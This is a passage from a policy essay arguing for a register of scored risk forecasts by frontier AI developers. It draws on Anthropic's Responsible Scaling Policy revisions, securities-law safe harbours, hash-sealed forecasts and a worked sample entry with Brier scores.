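| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No, but it must publish safety information | No; a state office will report yearly on developers | Probably not for an honest error; up to $3 million for repeated false statements |
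| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not among its main provisions | No | Government evaluations of models | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Not among its main provisions | No | Government review before release | The government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Not directly; growth limits could require private forecasts | No | Evaluators inside companies could do so | Liability for harm, whatever the developer predicted |

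## Objections to a duty to predict, and designs that answer them

Neither the European Union nor any American state yet requires AI developers to publish forecasts for someone else to score. There are good arguments against such a duty, and a badly designed one could make developers less candid.

### Promises made too early

Anthropic's experience is a strong argument against demanding precision too soon. Until February 2026, the company described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if those protections were not ready, although a footnote let it relax its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. According to GovAI, Anthropic's February rewrite dropped the implied pause, kept the existing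 protections, and moved more demanding ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some protections also looked impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

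Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, which also applies to predictions. Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed them, though he did not think the company's judgements were unreasonable. He also argued that a company that commits to a measure before it understands the problem may later have to do something useless, and that its staff will then follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose.

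Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy was meant to bind Anthropic to keep its promises when doing so became burdensome, or at least to admit that it had broken them. The new policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. On this view, a promise does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

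Predictions avoid most of Karnofsky's objection. A developer that forecasts a 40% chance of crossing a threshold has not committed to any action, so if the test turns out to be poor, it has wasted only a forecast rather than a year of engineering. Predictions also partly answer Mowshowitz's objection, because last year's forecast stays the same even if the company replaces its policy.

A published forecast might even have shown that the old promise would be hard to keep. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. Suppose Anthropic had published a 50% chance of reaching a threshold within two years and a 5% chance of having the protections ready by then. If the two were independent, the chance of reaching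 the threshold unprotected would have been 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Anyone relying on the promise would have known that Anthropic had almost even odds of having to pause or break it.

A prediction does not oblige anyone to act. A developer could forecast a 60% chance that its filter will fail, release the model anyway, and get a good score if the filter fails. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Karnofsky says that declaring a model had crossed the old policy's version of this threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. Under the new policy, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Karnofsky could argue that the company was able to be frank because the announcement did not force it to stop, while his critics could object that it kept going after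 meeting the threshold.

A forecast can constrain a company if one of the company's commitments depends on it, and one of Anthropic's commitments already depends on a forecast. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second condition is a prediction about competitors, but Anthropic does not have to publish it. If Anthropic published a 5% chance that any competitor would cross the threshold within a year, outsiders could reasonably ask whether the promised delay should begin.

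### Easy questions and moving thresholds

A developer that has to publish forecasts will be tempted to choose questions it cannot get wrong. Suppose it answers 50% to ten hard questions, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25. It then adds 90 near-certainties, gives each a probability of 99% and is right about all of them. Its average becomes

(10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.0001) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.025,

so it appears ten times as accurate. This trick fails if an auditor compares the developer with a rival forecaster who answers the same questions. If the rival scores 0.20 on the hard questions and does equally well on the easy ones, the developer's penalty is 25% higher than the rival's with or without the padding.

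Having outsiders choose the questions would be better still. The developer could object to a question because it is ambiguous, but not because the answer might be embarrassing.

Developers can also change a threshold as they approach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that would have required it to develop a full case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks bad, although Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year and Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report on its newest model.

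Some changes make a threshold easier to cross. In February, one of Anthropic's biological thresholds covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since a revision in May, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough. The company also changed other parts of the definition, so a forecast about "the novel weapons threshold" would have meant something different in June than in March.

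If a forecast includes a frozen copy of the whole definition it relies on, the developer can still improve its policy, and a judge can resolve the forecast under the original text. Anthropic already preserves the original wording of its past goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Even a frozen text can leave room for dispute about what counts as crossing a threshold. The day before Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, it wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met it. Both statements can be true, because the announcement relied on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A forecast that Anthropic would declare the threshold met in 2026 came true, but a forecast that one of its models would meet it that year may not. It is also unclear whether the roadmap's "as soon as early 2027" was too late or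 could still prove right. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording.

Rival forecasts on the same question can show whether a developer's prediction is bold or safe. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that by the middle of 2027 it will be clear that Anthropic was wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By early 2027, the piece instead expects AI that perhaps doubles the speed of research engineering in AI companies and usually succeeds at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. It also notes that Anthropic has not made its own probability clear, since only some of its statements sound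 like more than 50%.

But rival forecasters who lack inside information can do badly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After examining the company's internal data, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A developer could have predicted better than these outsiders just by reporting what it already knew. At least one rival forecaster should therefore have the same data access as the developer's staff.

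### When candour becomes evidence

Suppose a developer publishes a forecast giving a 30% chance that someone will break its biology filter within a year. It releases the model, an attacker breaks the filter, and people die. The victims' lawyers could show a jury the forecast as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. A company that had published no forecast would be harder to sue. Developers' lawyers would therefore advise them to publish low numbers, or none.

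Companies' financial forecasts raised a similar problem in American law. Shareholders often sued when a company missed a forecast and its share price fell, and companies complained that this made them afraid to say anything about the future. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which gives companies a "safe harbour" from liability for forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts and plans for new products.

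A company can qualify for protection in two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful" warnings about the important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. It also qualifies if shareholders fail to prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false. Many courts treat either one as enough, so good warnings may protect a company even if its executives did not believe the forecast.

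The protection applies only to private lawsuits by investors, so the government can still act. It does not cover false statements about the present or forecasts made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public. The second exclusion affects Anthropic, which filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. In it, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares, worth about $61 billion at the middle of the estimated price range. Anthropic had announced in an earlier version of the same document that it had met its research threshold. The 1995 safe harbour does not protect the expectations behind that announcement, although an older court-made rule gives some protection to forecasts with specific warnings.

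The evidence that the safe harbour improved disclosure is encouraging but limited. In a 2001 study of high-technology companies, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that more companies issued sales and earnings forecasts after the Act, and that the average number of forecasts per company rose. But the study covers the late-1990s technology boom, when companies had other reasons to issue forecasts. Nelson and Adam Pritchard later found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks and revised their warnings more from year to year. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits improves warnings, so a law that removed the threat completely might make them worse.

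Anthropic's share offering shows that legal risk can also make a company more candid. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner reports that a week later it added that this had already happened. American courts have held that a warning about what "may" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. That may or may not be why Anthropic made the change. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the first version. Legal scrutiny seems better at getting companies to disclose specific facts than at getting them to give a fair overall picture.

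The 1995 Act would not help a developer sued by the victims of an attack, so protecting risk forecasts in such suits would need a separate law. One model is the rule that stops lawyers from using the US National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages. A similar law could stop lawyers from using a registered risk forecast to prove that a developer was negligent. Victims could still use the test results and internal decisions behind the forecast.

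The protection should not cover statements about the present, such as whether a filter is running, or forecasts that the developer's staff did not believe, whatever caveats came with them. A developer that forecast a 60% chance of disaster and then took no precautions should also lose the protection, because the purpose is to encourage warnings that people act on. If the law protected only developers that register forecasts, keeping quiet would no longer be the legally safer choice.

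No such law would stop a newspaper from printing "Company admits 30% chance of bioweapon filter failure", or a customer from choosing a supplier that publishes less. This is a good reason to apply the duty to all leading developers at once.

### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts could help attackers or competitors. A developer that predicts how its filter will fail shows attackers where to look, and one that predicts its next model's abilities shows competitors what is possible and perhaps how soon. Anthropic gave the second reason for redacting most of METR's key evidence in November, including forecasts of how future models would perform on various measures. As a result, the public knows that Anthropic expects enough progress to meet its threshold, but not which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

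Secrecy can also change what readers conclude. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company reported a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

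A developer can prove that it made a forecast without revealing what it was. It writes down the forecast, adds a long random string, and puts the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. Then it publishes the code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. Without the random string, a rival who knew the wording of the question could try all 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% until one gave the published code. The developer also cannot feasibly find a different text that produces the same code. When it later reveals the forecast and the random string, anyone can hash them again and check that the code matches.

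A developer could still cheat with sealed forecasts. For ten yes-or-no questions, it could seal all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers and later open only the one that proved right. Whoever keeps the register should therefore accept only one sealed forecast per question, hold a copy of the text and the random string, and open the forecast on a fixed date even if the developer objects.

The date for opening a sealed forecast should depend on how long its contents stay useful to others. A forecast of a model's test scores is much less useful to rivals once they can test the model themselves, so the developer could unseal it a few months after release. If the forecast is about whether a filter will fail, the developer could publish the probability immediately and seal only the method it expects attackers to use.

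However, a sealed forecast gives no warning until someone opens it, so a regulator should see it on the day the developer makes it. That regulator must be able to keep secrets and have staff who understand the forecast, and the United States does not yet have one for frontier AI. Informed employees provide another check, but Anthropic has narrowed the access it promises them. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to see its completely unredacted risk reports. Since July 2026, the company has promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

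### Good scores and false comfort

A developer could forecast small failures accurately for years and still be badly wrong about catastrophe, because small failures are weak evidence about the last step to disaster. Officials who saw the good record might relax as the danger grew.

Measured targets can also draw effort away from unmeasured risks. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old security standard led the company to concentrate on a few defenses, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that it therefore invested too little in ordinary security work, which protects against many more threats. Similarly, a developer with a published score for its biology filter might put its best people on the filter and neglect a danger the register does not cover.

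Good and bad scores should therefore have different consequences. Suppose that half of all developers understand the worst risks well. Of these, 80% get good scores on small matters, as do 60% of the others. A good score then raises the probability that a developer understands the worst risks only from 50% to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%,

while a bad score lowers it to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 33%.

With these numbers, a bad score is more informative than a good one, so it would make sense to require extra precautions from developers that forecast badly without relaxing any for those that forecast well. The true percentages are unknown, and if accuracy on small matters is unrelated to judgement about catastrophes, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests, neither score is informative about the worst risks. A bad score would still show that the developer had misjudged the narrower danger it was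 forecasting.

This arrangement would not stop a company from advertising its good scores, or a minister from quoting them. Beside each score, the register could list the dangers that no question covered, but many readers would probably ignore the list.

### A sample register entry

The developer, the test and all the numbers in the entry below are invented. As in the earlier safety buffer example, the danger level is 80 points on a test, here one of hacking. The developer starts preparing stronger protections at 60 and tests every six months, so it is relying on scores to rise by less than 20 points between tests.

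| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the developer's best score rise by 20 points or more between 1 January and 30 June 2027, counting unreleased models? |
| Frozen text | The test's 100 secret tasks and marking guide, with five tries per task and up to 200 staff-hours of preparation |
| Condition | The developer trains or upgrades at least one model in that period. Otherwise the forecast lapses, and the register publishes the reason |
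| Forecasts | Developer: 10%. Outside group with the same access to data: 25%. Panel using public information: 20% |
| Who sets the question | An independent board, which chooses 20 questions a year from outsiders' suggestions. The developer has two weeks to point out ambiguities but has no veto |
| Who judges it | An outside laboratory, which the board pays from a levy on all leading developers |
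| Who sees the forecasts | The regulator on the day they are made; the public on 30 September 2027 |
| Missing result | Counts as a rise of 20 points or more |

The board could adapt Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers. Under these rules, the reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also says that reviewers' income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, which is a good reason to pay the laboratory from a levy.

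Suppose the developer's best score is 50 in January and 73 in May. The laboratory reports a rise of 23 points, so the answer is yes. The developer's Brier penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.56 for the outside group and 0.64 for the panel. The developer must publish an explanation within 30 days of the opening date, including how much of its error came from more computing power, better training methods and better preparation for the test.

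One surprise could be bad luck, so stronger consequences would depend on the whole year's record. Suppose the developer gave a probability of 10% in each of its 20 forecasts and all of them resolve.

| Events that happened | Consequence | Chance if 10% is right | Chance if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | A published explanation of each | 96% | 24% |
| 5 or 6 | Also an outside review of how the developer makes its forecasts, with access to internal ones | 4% | 37% |
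| 7 or more | Also an added safety margin for at least a year | 0.2% | 39% |

For hacking, the added margin could mean preparing stronger protections at 50 points instead of 60. The developer would then have room for a 30-point rise between tests, which would cover a rise of 23. The probabilities in the table assume independent events, so the board should spread its questions over different dangers and protections. It should also check whether a single new model caused several of the surprises.

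A developer might exaggerate every risk to avoid the penalties, because the limits of five and seven events are based on its own forecasts and would be higher if it gave higher probabilities. The board could discourage this by requiring monthly tests of any danger to which the developer gives 30% or more. Exaggerating would also worsen the developer's Brier score. If the true rate were 10%, writing 30% for everything would raise its expected score from 0.09 to 0.13. The exaggeration would also be easy to see by comparison with the outside group's forecasts.
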